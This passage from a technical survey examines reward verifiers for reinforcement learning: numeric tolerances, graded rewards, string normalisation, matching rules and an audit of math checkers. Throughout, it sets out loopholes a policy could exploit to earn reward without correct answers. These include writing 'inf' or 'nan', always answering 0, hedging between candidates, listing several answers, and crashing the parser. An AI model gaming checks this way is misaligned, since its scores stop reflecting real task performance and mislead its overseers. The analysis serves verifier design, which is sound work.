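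The combined rule fixes the problem at zero. *ARS-VLM* (2026), a method for training image-and-text models without backpropagation, uses it with $a = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.001$, so the allowance is 0.001 for references up to 1 in size and grows in proportion after that. But for small references the combined rule is an absolute tolerance and has the same flaw. The cascade that Rastogi and colleagues use for exam questions has an absolute allowance of 0.01, so it accepts 0 for every reference smaller than 0.01. Because they convert scientific notation to ordinary numbers before comparing, a policy asked for the charge of an electron, $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs, could pass by writing 0 or the mass of the electron. Exam questions often avoid this by asking only for the number in front of a stated power of ten. It would be safer to apply the absolute allowance only when the reference is exactly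 zero.

*Grounding the Score* (2026), a method for checking what a model's reasoning asserts about an image, puts the safeguard in the denominator. It accepts a claimed value $x$ against an independent value $c$ if

$$\frac{|x - c|}{\max(|x|, 1)} < 0.15$$

This avoids division by zero, but any two probabilities less than 0.15 apart now match, so 0.4 would pass for the dice question. The denominator also contains the claim instead of the value used to check it, so the rule allows larger errors above that value than below it. When $c$ is 100, the rule accepts claims from about 87 to 117.6.

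A tolerance that depends on the policy's own answer can make a verifier accept wrong answers. Python reads the text "inf" as infinity. If the tolerance is 1% of the larger of the answer and the reference, both the error and the tolerance are infinite, so a hand-written check that the error is less than or equal to the tolerance accepts "inf" for every question. The text "nan" ("not a number") passes any check that rejects an answer when its error exceeds the tolerance, because every such comparison with it is false. *ARS-VLM* prevents both failures by comparing values only if both are finite.

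### Off-by-one errors

The allowance under a relative tolerance grows with the reference, and eventually it exceeds 1. An answer that is one too high passes when $1 \le \tau\,|y^*|$, which means

$$|y^*| \ge \frac{1}{\tau}$$

With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier accepts an answer that is off by one only if the reference is at least 10,000. It accepts 10,001 for a reference of 10,000, because the relative error is exactly 0.0001, but rejects 10,000 for a reference of 9,999, because the relative error is 1/9,999, or about 0.00010001.

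Xin, whose audit of four checkers came out in September 2026, measured this directly by adding one to correct answers. Three of the checkers rejected every altered answer. The fourth, a cascade with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, gave these results:

| Size of the reference | Altered answers judged | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0% |
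| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 and above | 75 | 100% |

The overall false positive rate was 16.0%, but that rate depends only on the share of test references that were 10,000 or more. The same checker would have a false positive rate of 0% on a dataset of small answers and 100% on a dataset of city populations.

A tolerance of 0.0001 is strict by the standards of this field. At 1% the threshold is 100, and at 5% it is 20.

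This matters for questions where the typical mistake is being off by one. There are 10,001 whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, but a policy that leaves out one endpoint will answer 10,000, and the verifier will accept it. If the policy makes the same mistake on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, the verifier will reject its answer of 100. Training then reinforces the faulty reasoning on large numbers and discourages it on small ones.

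Counts should therefore usually get an exact match, unless nobody could count exactly, as with the number of people in a photograph of a crowd. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a model for images and text, requires an exact match for small counts and gives graded credit based on relative error for large ones. That seems right for counting objects in images, but it would be wrong for the question about whole numbers, which has a large answer that can be proved. The size of the reference answer can't distinguish these cases, so the choice between exact match and graded credit has to depend on the label that routes the question.

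### Years, percentages, units and rounding

Years are the clearest case of a number that needs an exact match. *CHARTQAPRO* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, accepts a numeric answer if its relative error is at most 5%, but requires years to match exactly. Without this exception, the 5% rule would accept any year within about 100 years of the right one.

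Their formula requires an exact match only when the reference and the answer are both years. Read literally, it accepts 2015.5 for a reference of 2009, because 2015.5 is not a year and so the 5% rule applies. This hardly matters for a benchmark, since the models it tests haven't trained on its scoring rule. A policy in training could learn to give such answers, so a training verifier should choose the rule from the stored type alone.

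Some researchers have used tolerances tighter than 5%. Masry and colleagues' annotators accepted only differences below 1% when they checked each other's estimates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, chose 2% for charts with no printed values, on the grounds that people's estimates consistently fall within that margin. Their results don't fully support this, since the people who took their test scored 78.6% under the 2% rule, ranging from 94% on computer-generated line charts to 52% on real charts that combine several types. Some of the misses may come from misread questions, but 2% looks too tight for at least some charts.

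A tolerance set as a percentage of the reference answer may also be unsuitable for chart reading, because misjudging the top of a bar by a millimetre produces the same absolute error whether the bar is short or tall. Suppose a careful reader is accurate to within one unit on an axis from 0 to 100. With a 2% tolerance, that reader can pass on a bar at 90, where the allowance is 1.8, but will usually fail on a bar at 2, where it is 0.04. A tolerance set as a fraction of the axis range would treat both bars alike, but the dataset would have to store the range of each axis.

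Percentages are ambiguous because "25%", "25" and "0.25" can all mean the same thing. The verifier in *Omni-R1* (2026), a project on reasoning with text and images, tries numeric matching first and reads percentages as numbers. If a parser turns "25%" into 0.25 and the dataset stores the reference as 25, the two values differ by a factor of 100 and the verifier rejects a correct answer. A verifier that accepts either reading avoids this, but it will also accept 25% when the correct answer is 0.25%. It is better to store the reference in a stated form and ask for that form in the prompt.

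Relative tolerance also treats a percentage and its complement inconsistently. If 98% of patients survive an operation, a 5% tolerance accepts any survival rate from 93.1% upwards. If the question asks for the death rate instead, the reference is 2%, and the verifier accepts only 1.9% to 2.1%. A policy that answers 95% to the first question and 5% to the second would pass the first and fail the second, even though the two answers are equivalent. An absolute tolerance in percentage points would either accept both answers or reject both.

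A verifier that ignores units can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference answer is "5 km", it rejects "5000 m" and accepts "5 m". Masry and colleagues address this by telling the model in the prompt to leave out units but keep words and letters for size, such as "million" or "K", exactly as the chart shows them. This makes comparison easy, but it penalises a model that correctly writes 5,000,000 for "5 million", unless the parser converts both to the same number.

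Rounding error in the reference answer is the easiest problem to overlook. If the dataset stores one third as 0.33, the exact answer 1/3 has a relative error of 1.01%, so a 1% tolerance rejects it, as does the combined rule with both limits at 0.001. Both rules accept the less accurate answer 0.33. A number rounded to $d$ decimal places can be off by up to $0.5 \times 10^{-d}$, so the absolute tolerance should be at least that large. A reference with two significant figures can have a relative error of nearly 5% (1.0 might stand for 1.049), and one with three can have a relative error of nearly 0.5%. No single tolerance suits a dataset that mixes the two, but a program can set the tolerance for each reference by counting its digits.

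### Credit for being close

Graded rewards can separate numeric answers that a binary verifier would score the same, as they do for boxes. On hard questions such ties can dominate training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run on competition mathematics in which about 70% of the steps produced no update because every answer scored 0. The simplest graded reward falls from 1 to 0 as the error $e$ grows from 0 to the tolerance $\delta$:

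$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{e}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the reward falls linearly. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the penalty for small errors and makes the reward drop more steeply near the limit. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, the formula approaches the binary rule.

Zhang and colleagues use a different curve for charts. With $d$ for the relative error and a limit of 2%, the reward is

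$$r = \left(1 - \frac{d}{0.02}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } d < 0.02, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The curves differ a good deal:

| Error as a share of the limit | Binary | Power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Linear | Power, $\alpha = 2$ | Zhang and colleagues' quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
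| 75% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Zhang and colleagues' reward curve falls fastest at zero error and flattens out towards the 2% limit, although they describe it as gentle for small errors and harsher near the limit. If the reference is 50 and the policy answers 50.5, an error of 1%, the reward is 0.25. The power form with $\alpha = 2$ fits their description and would give a reward of 0.75 for the same answer.

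Their results don't show whether the shape of the reward mattered, because their ablations vary the training stages and keep the reward fixed. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on their benchmark from 60.7% to 67.1% when it reasoned step by step. The untrained model scored 66.3% when it answered directly, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy the model had lost by reasoning step by step.

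A narrow limit also removes much of the benefit of graded scores, because they only rank answers that are already close. If all eight rollouts are off by 3% or more, they all score 0 under the 2% rule, just as they would under a binary one. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing 3,400 training questions that the model could answer some of the time.

Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, a method for training a small model with guidance from a larger one, avoid a cut-off altogether. They give a wrong numeric answer a closeness score of

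$$p = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat{y} - y^*| / \max(|y^*|, 1)}$$

If the reference is 72, an answer of 71 scores 0.99, 36 scores 0.67 and 720 scores 0.10. An answer of 0 scores 0.5 for every reference with an absolute value of at least 1, because its relative error is then 1, and it scores more than 0.5 for smaller references. A policy could therefore get at least half the closeness score on the whole dataset by always answering 0, without reading a question. An answer between 0 and the correct value never scores below 0.5, while an answer that is too high can score almost nothing, so a policy that has to guess is better off guessing low.

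The weights keep this in check. A correct answer earns 0.30, plus up to 0.15 depending on how many of the four rollouts agree on the most common answer. A wrong answer earns only 0.10 times its closeness score, so a constant 0 earns 0.05, or between a ninth and a seventh of what a correct answer earns. Small weights work here because Jha and Kumar multiply the loss for imitating a rollout by its reward, so a small reward produces a small update. (The update is still in the wrong direction. It makes the answer 0 slightly more likely.)

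The same weights would not protect a policy trained with GRPO. If seven rollouts answer 720 and one answers 0, the rollout that answers 0 gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the closeness score has a weight of 0.10 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

Partial credit seemed to help. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.8% to 66.3%, the largest drop from removing any one component. It is less clear that rewarding closeness was the reason. Jha and Kumar report that only about 12% of wrong rollouts had a closeness score above 0.1. For references of at least 1, any number between −8 times and 10 times the reference scores above 0.1, so most of the other 88% probably contained no readable number. Partial credit may have worked largely by rewarding the model for finishing with any number at all.

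A more basic objection, which Verma raises as a warning, is that scoring mathematics answers by closeness can reward a wrong process that happens to land near the right number. On a word problem with the answer 72, a solution that reaches 71 by using the wrong operation is no better than one that reaches 20 through a slip in the last line. Graded numeric rewards belong mainly in estimation tasks, such as estimating the height of a bar or the length of a delay, where a smaller error does make a better answer.

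### Hedging

Suppose a chart has one bar at 40 and another at 50, and the policy assigns each a probability of one half of being the bar the question is about. With a binary reward and an absolute tolerance of 5, answering either 40 or 50 earns an average reward of 0.5. Answering 45 always earns a reward of 1, even though neither bar has that height.

The policy doesn't have to plan this. Over many such questions, rollouts that end halfway between the candidates pass more often than rollouts that commit to one, so GRPO makes them more likely. Reward goes up while the policy gets worse at working out which bar the question means. (If the rule requires an error strictly below 5, then 45 fails, but a tolerance of 5.1 brings the problem back.)

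Whether a graded reward also encourages hedging depends on its curve. For the same two bars and a limit of 10, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Answer 45 | Answer 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic, $(1 - e/10)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With $\alpha = 2$, a certain moderate error loses less reward on average than an even chance of a large one, so the policy does better by hedging. Under the linear reward, hedging and committing to one answer do equally well. The other two curves fall steeply as soon as the answer leaves the reference, so the policy does better by committing. Zhang and colleagues don't make this argument for the quadratic curve, and it depends on the curve being steep where they describe it as gentle.

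With a binary rule, keeping the tolerance below half the gap between answers that the policy might confuse prevents one answer from being accepted for both. With a relative tolerance $\tau$, one answer can be accepted for two candidates if the ratio of the larger to the smaller is at most $(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)$. This limit is about 1.11 at 5% and 1.02 at 1%, so a 5% rule can accept the same answer whether the correct value is 100 or 110.

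Hedging is only a fault when the question has a definite answer that the policy should be able to find. When the outcome is genuinely uncertain, a middling answer may be exactly what the designer wants, and the reward determines which kind of middle the policy learns to report:

| Reward | Best answer under uncertainty | Where that is useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | The single most probable value | Counts, years and labels |
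| Binary, within a tolerance | The centre of the window that contains the most probability | Decisions where any error inside the limit is harmless and any error outside it makes the answer useless |
| Linear decay with a wide limit, or minus the absolute error | The median | Estimates that should be close in a typical case |
| Power decay with $\alpha = 2$ and a wide limit, or minus the squared error | The mean | Quantities that somebody will add up, such as costs or staff hours |

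The median and mean entries follow from the formulas. If the limit covers every plausible value, the average linear reward is 1 minus the average absolute error divided by $\delta$, so the median, which minimises average absolute error, is the best answer. With $\alpha = 2$, the reward depends on average squared error instead, which the mean minimises. If the limit is narrower, values beyond it earn 0 however far away they are, so rare extreme values stop influencing the best answer, and it moves towards where the values are most densely packed.

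### Predicting the length of transit delays

In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) trained language models to read service alerts from New York's transit authority and predict how many minutes a disruption would last. Their dataset has 21,092 incidents from April 2020 onward, and the correct answers are heavily skewed. The median is 13 minutes, but the mean is 42.6 because a few incidents last for hours, and the longest lasted more than two and a half days.

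The reference durations are estimates, because the alerts don't include how long an incident lasted. Fang and colleagues ran a language model on each sequence of alerts eight times and used a vote across the runs to decide whether one of the alerts reported that the incident was over. They took the time of that alert as the end. They started with roughly 50,000 raw events and dropped incidents without such an alert, so the remaining incidents may not be typical.

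They compared three rewards:

- minus the absolute error in minutes;
- a binary reward of 1 if the error is less than $\delta$;
- the graded power formula, with various values of $\delta$ and $\alpha$.

A reward equal to minus the absolute error has no lower limit, so under GRPO one very wrong rollout can distort the advantages of the others in its group. Suppose seven rollouts are off by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes and the eighth is off by 600. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get between +0.35 and +0.41, so training barely distinguishes an error of 2 minutes from one of 14. If the reward instead decays linearly to zero at an error of 30 minutes and stays there, those two errors get advantages of +1.07 and −0.40.

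The absolute-error reward also had a loophole, because an unreadable answer counted as an error of $\delta$. With $\delta = 30$, a policy that was likely to be off by an hour would get a higher reward by writing no number. The policies don't seem to have exploited this, since the share of readable answers rose to 100% in most settings.

The models were four open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each trained for 100 steps with eight rollouts per question, under either GRPO or DAPO, a variant that skips groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. The strongest results compare with simpler methods as follows:

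| Method | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 | Within 30 | Mean absolute error (minutes) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded reward ($\delta = 10$, $\alpha = 2$) | 47.1% | 60.1% | 79.1% | 39.9 | 19,443 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graded reward ($\delta = 30$, $\alpha = 1$) | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 | 19,110 |
| Support vector regression on the alert's tokens | 34.9% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 30.9 | 13,174 |
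| Average for the type of incident | 22.6% | 43.0% | 69.2% | 41.7 | 15,370 |
| Average for all incidents | 3.1% | 7.4% | 37.6% | 50.6 | 17,631 |

The best trained model's share of answers within five minutes of the correct value was 12 percentage points higher than the best classical method's, a relative gain of 35%. But the classical method, a regression that long predates language models, had a lower mean error than every trained model. The trained models also had a higher squared error than always answering with the overall average would.

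Ten invented delays show how one model can win by one measure and lose by another. Delays of 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 20, 40, 90 and 216 minutes have the same median and mean as the real dataset. If a policy can't tell these incidents apart and has to give one answer for all of them, it gets:

| Answer | Within 5 minutes | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, in the densest window | 60% | 33.8 | 4,987 |
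| 13, the median | 50% | 33.4 | 4,800 |
| 42.6, the mean | 10% | 44.2 | 3,924 |

A reward with a narrow tolerance trains the policy to answer about 10. That answer suits a passenger deciding whether to wait, but an agency that used the same answers to plan staff hours would schedule less than a quarter of the time it needed.

The invented delays also suggest a baseline that the comparison lacks, a constant chosen for accuracy within five minutes. Fang and colleagues used the mean, which is a poor choice for that measure. They report that delays from passenger incidents and mechanical faults, which make up 55% of the data, mostly cluster between 5 and 15 minutes, so always answering 10 would have been much harder to beat. Some of the 35% gain may come from learning where short delays cluster rather than from reading the alerts better, although the regression could learn this pattern too.

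To test the rewards against each other, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with each one. The percentages here follow from the relative changes they report:

| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 | Within 30 | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear decay, $\delta = 30$ | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 |
| Minus the absolute error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 39.4 |
| Binary, $\delta = 30$ | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 40.6 |

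Fang and colleagues call the switch to a binary reward catastrophic because it reduced accuracy at a five-minute tolerance by 10.6% in relative terms. But that reward was the same for an error of 1 minute as for one of 29, so the policy had no incentive to get within five. A binary reward with a five-minute tolerance would have been a fairer comparison. Accuracy within 30 minutes is more informative because it is exactly what the binary reward measures, and the policy trained on that reward still scored 3.5 points lower. The graded reward therefore probably helped the policy learn, as well as giving it a different target. The gap between linear decay and minus the absolute error is small enough that a repeat run might reverse it.

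For Llama, lowering the graded reward's $\alpha$ setting from 2 to 0.5 reduced mean absolute error by 9.2% but also reduced accuracy to within five minutes by 7.4%.

The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap in mean absolute error. In the invented example, answering 10 instead of the median adds only 0.4 minutes to the error, while the trained models' error was about 8 minutes higher than the regression's. Even when the reward directly favoured a small absolute error, the mean error ended at 39.4 minutes. The models seem to have been worse at recognising the long incidents, perhaps because 100 steps is a short run. They came closest to the regression when the prompt included a table of typical durations for each type of incident. The table lowered the mean error to about 34 minutes but also cut accuracy within five minutes by 8.9%.

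## Text answers: normalising and matching strings

A program can measure how wrong a number is by subtracting it from the reference, but it has no equivalent measure for words. "Seagul" is one letter away from "seagull" and means the same bird, while "North Korea" is two letters away from "South Korea" and means a different country. A text verifier therefore starts with *normalisation*, which rewrites the answer and the reference into a common form to remove differences that shouldn't count. It then applies a matching rule that sets how alike the two results have to be.

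### Normalisation, step by step

Suppose the reference is "Café Royal" and the policy's box contains `\text{The Café Royal.}`, with the é stored as a plain e followed by a separate accent character. (Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows both ways of storing é.) String equality rejects this answer. Six steps turn both strings into "café royal", but each step can also merge two answers that it should have kept apart:

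| Step | The answer afterwards | A pair it rightly merges | A pair it wrongly merges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove LaTeX wrappers | The Café Royal. | `\text{Seagull}` and `Seagull` | `\sqrt{2}` and `2`, if the code deletes every command and brace |
| Unify Unicode characters | The Café Royal., now with a single-character é | The two ways of storing é | 2⁵ and 25 |
| Convert to lower case | the café royal. | "Seagull" and "seagull" | "US" and "us" |
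| Delete punctuation | the café royal | "Seagull." and "Seagull" | 3.5 and 35 |
| Delete articles | café royal, with a space in front | "The Beatles" and "Beatles" | "hepatitis A" and "hepatitis" |
| Tidy whitespace | café royal | "New York" with one space and with two | "ice" and "cream" on separate lines, and "ice cream" |

Some of these mistakes are easy to avoid. Only two of Unicode's normal forms, NFKC and NFKD, turn a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5. NFC joins the e to its accent and leaves the exponent unchanged. The code can also remove `\text{}` by name instead of deleting everything that starts with a backslash.

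Steps can also combine to merge different answers. Lowercasing and removing articles turn both "The Who" and "WHO" into "who", although neither step alone would make the rock band match the World Health Organization. The order of the steps matters too. If the program deletes punctuation first, "A.I." becomes "ai", but if it deletes articles first, the usual search pattern treats the "A" as an article and leaves only "i". In either order, removing articles turns a multiple-choice answer of "A" into an empty string, so an empty answer would match it.

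Most wrong merges do no harm, because few questions have both "US" and "us" as plausible answers. They matter when a policy might give either answer to the same question. A policy that can't tell hepatitis A from hepatitis B could learn to write "hepatitis", which passes whenever the reference is "hepatitis A". A policy could also misplace a decimal point and write 35 instead of 3.5, which is a good reason to send numbers to a numeric verifier before normalising them as text.

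Two verifiers described as using "normalised exact match" may score the same answer differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) trains an agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, with a verifier that lowercases answers and strips punctuation and articles. The verifier in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) also lowercases answers and strips punctuation, but it keeps articles. If the reference is "Beatles", the answer "The Beatles" would score 1 with the first verifier and 0 with the second.

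### Matching rules

The strictest rule after normalisation is exact match, usually against a list of accepted answers, or *aliases*. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a method for training models to search for information, defines it as

$$R_{\text{EM}}(a, \mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(a) = N(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the policy's answer, $\mathcal{A}$ is the list and $N$ is the normalisation. Aliases fix the cases that no normalisation can, such as "gull" for "seagull" or "NYC" for "New York City". Somebody has to think of them in advance, though, and the format invites a mistake. If a question asks for both founders of a company and the dataset stores their names as a list, this rule gives full credit for naming one.

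*Substring match*, which some researchers call cover exact match, accepts any answer that contains the reference. This helps when the policy writes a sentence instead of a name, but it also accepts "not Paris" for "Paris". Short aliases make false matches much more likely. If "US" is an alias for "United States", then after lowercasing the rule accepts "Russia", "Austria" and "Australia", because they all contain "us". Matching only whole words prevents these alias errors.

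*Average normalised Levenshtein similarity* (ANLS) counts edits. The Levenshtein distance $d$ between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity for one answer and one reference is

$$s(a, a^*) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{d(a, a^*)}{\max(|a|, |a^*|)} & \text{if } \dfrac{d(a, a^*)}{\max(|a|, |a^*|)} < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

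where $|a|$ is the number of characters. With several references, the answer gets its highest similarity to any of them, and ANLS is the average over all questions:

$$\text{ANLS} = \frac{1}{N_q} \sum_{i=1}^{N_q} \max_{a^* \in \mathcal{A}_i} s(a_i, a^*)$$

Here $N_q$ is the number of questions. The measure comes from work on reading signs and labels in photographs, where a model that misreads one letter has still read most of the text correctly. Masry and colleagues use it for text answers about charts, but keep exact match for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The measure is riskier for charts because many chart questions ask about trends, and answering "increase" when the correct answer is "decrease" scores 0.75.

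*Word-overlap F1* compares words instead of characters. If the answer has $m$ words, the reference has $n$ and they share $c$, then precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{c}{m} \qquad R = \frac{c}{n} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2c}{m + n}$$

When a question has several reference answers, *PiCA* (2026), another method for training search agents, uses the highest F1 score against any of them. F1 ignores word order, so "dog bites man" scores 1 against "man bites dog". It also gives no credit for words that nearly match, so "seagulls" scores 0 against "seagull".

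For the bird question, with "seagull" as the only reference, the rules give these scores after normalisation:

| Answer | Correct? | Exact | Substring | ANLS | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seagull. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seagul | Yes, misspelt | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Gull | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| A white seagull | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Eagle | No | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
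| Not a seagull | No | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Seagull, eagle, pigeon | No, a list | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the reference answer is "seagull", ANLS gives "eagle" the same score as "gull" and a higher score than "a white seagull". Such errors add a little noise to a benchmark, but in training they can determine an update. If one of eight rollouts answers "eagle" and the other seven answer "pigeon", which scores 0, GRPO reinforces "eagle".

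Mathematical expressions need a separate rule because equal expressions, such as $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2 + 2x + 1$, can be written as different strings. A *symbolic equivalence* check parses both strings into expressions, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the result simplifies to zero. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, recommend programs of this kind for mathematics because strict string matching rejects too many correct answers. Their example is a check that might treat pi and 3.1415926 as equivalent. Those two numbers aren't equal, so a checker that accepts the pair must also compare decimal values within a tolerance.

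Equality is sometimes too loose a test, because a policy can pass it by copying the expression from the question. For "What is 17 × 24?", the answer $17 \times 24$ equals the reference, 408. For "Factor $x^2 - 1$", the answer $x^2 - 1$ equals the reference, $(x-1)(x+1)$. The verifier therefore also has to check the form of the answer, for example by requiring a single number whenever the reference is one.

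Strict matching may harm training less than its error rate suggests. Tang and colleagues trained models on MATH by raising the probability of the stored reference answer given the policy's reasoning. This gives no direct credit for other ways of writing the answer, which would require adding up the probabilities of every equivalent string. Their better variant did about as well on test questions as reinforcement learning with a symbolic checker, although it lagged on the training questions. This is only weak evidence, because the two methods differ in more than how they compare answers.

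### An audit of four mathematical checkers

Hugging Face, the company behind Math-Verify, had reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and it blamed LaTeX parsing. In September 2026, Xin investigated the causes of such failures.

To find false negatives without human judges, Xin rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning and asks the checker to compare the rewrite with the original. Any rejection is then a false negative. Xin used 43 transformations in 14 categories. Some preserve meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`. Others change it, and those produced the off-by-one results in the section on numeric tolerance. For the rest, such as adding a unit or the words "The answer is", whether a checker should accept the rewrite depends on what it is meant to handle. Of the 4,990 distinct reference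 answers, 2,000 were synthetic and the others came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin asked the four checkers for a total of 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the four are settings of Math-Verify: its default, which looks for LaTeX, and one that looks only for plain expressions. Another is the string normaliser from *DeepSeekMath*, which cleans up formatting and then compares text. The last is a cascade that tries exact match, then a numeric comparison, then symbolic equivalence. These are the results for the rewrites that preserve meaning:

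| Checker | Rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted when it returned a verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% | about 42% |

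The scores from 53.8% to 95.2% come from different inputs, as the second column shows, although Xin describes them as a spread on identical inputs. Xin scored each checker only on the categories its developers say it handles. This is fair to the developers but favours checkers that cover few categories. The last column uses Xin's rejection rates for the excluded categories to compare all four checkers on the same rewrites. In that comparison, the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade, and the plain-expression setting does even worse than before.

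The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of pairs when given identical inputs. The acceptance rates imply that about 44% of the rewrites passed only under the LaTeX setting and about 6% passed only under the plain setting, so neither setting is always stricter. Two teams could both report using Math-Verify and still have trained on very different rewards.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the rejections in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain setting. Both settings accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop or a line break follows it.

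The 93.0% partly reflects how many rewrites of each kind Xin generated, since whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up half of the test. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these. It rejected set rewrites at almost the same rate (37.5%), but they caused only 3.8% of its failures because there were only 634 of them. Xin's diagnosis still holds, because the setting rejected only about 3% of all rewrites other than whitespace and punctuation. Trimming full stops and line breaks from the end of an answer before calling the library would be an easy fix.

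The string normaliser has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It rejected only 4.4% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites but 35.1% of those involving square roots. It also rejected every answer still inside `\boxed{}`, because it is designed for answers that another program has already extracted. The LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of these boxed answers.

A checker can fail on a correct answer by returning "false", or by crashing or timing out and returning nothing. When the cascade failed on correct rewrites, it was always because a parsing error meant it returned no verdict. Just over half of these errors involved fractions that weren't in lowest terms. The string normaliser's failures were all rejections.

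The two failures need different fixes. The cascade's parser has to accept more notation, while the string normaliser has to treat more answers as equal. The distinction also matters for false positives, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of 0% without having judged any of them. Xin therefore reports "not applicable" where a checker returned no verdicts.

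It is safer to score rollouts without a verdict 0, like other parse failures, than to drop them from the GRPO group. A wrong answer usually gets a negative advantage and a dropped one gets none, so dropping them would give the policy an incentive to write something that crashes the parser when its answer is likely to be wrong.

**What the audit leaves open.** Xin trained no models, so the audit doesn't show how much these rejections matter. A policy might quickly learn to leave the full stop out of its box. Real models also don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite in equal numbers. Removing the synthetic answers changes the results too. The acceptance rates become 57.5% for the plain setting, 84.1% for the LaTeX setting, 87.8% for the string normaliser and 88.3% for the cascade. The top two swap places, although Xin writes that the ordering is preserved, and the gap between the highest and lowest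 rates shrinks from about 41 points to 31.

### Listing several answers

Most of the failures in the audit are correct answers that a checker rejected. Looser rules accept some of these, but they also let the policy earn credit for hedging, much as a wide numeric tolerance does. In text, the policy can hedge by listing several answers.

Suppose the policy has narrowed a question down to four one-word candidates, which it gives probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It can answer with the likeliest or list several. The average rewards are:

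| Candidates listed | Exact match | Substring | F1 | Full credit if F1 is above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under substring match, a model raises its expected score with every extra candidate answer it lists. F1 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Adding a second candidate lowers the score for a correct one from 1 to 2/3, so it still raises the expected score whenever the second candidate is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. Giving a single answer is always the best strategy only under exact match.

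The last column shows the rule that *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses to train models that operate websites and phone apps. When the policy types text, the verifier compares it with what a demonstrator typed and gives full credit if F1 is above 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", "Paris London" passes with an F1 of 0.67. An answer that contains all $n$ words of the reference passes as long as it has fewer than $3n$ words. An answer can also pass without containing the whole reference. "Flights to London" scores 0.67 against "flights to Paris", so an agent that searches for the wrong city gets full credit for the text.

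Yang and colleagues had a reason to be lenient, since there are often several valid texts to type and the dataset records only one. Their analysis treats acceptance as reliable and rejection as ambiguous, so their method can shrink the updates from rejected actions. But at this threshold some acceptances are wrong. They report no sign that the policy exploited these errors, and about 60% of the actions in their main dataset are clicks, which have no text to compare.

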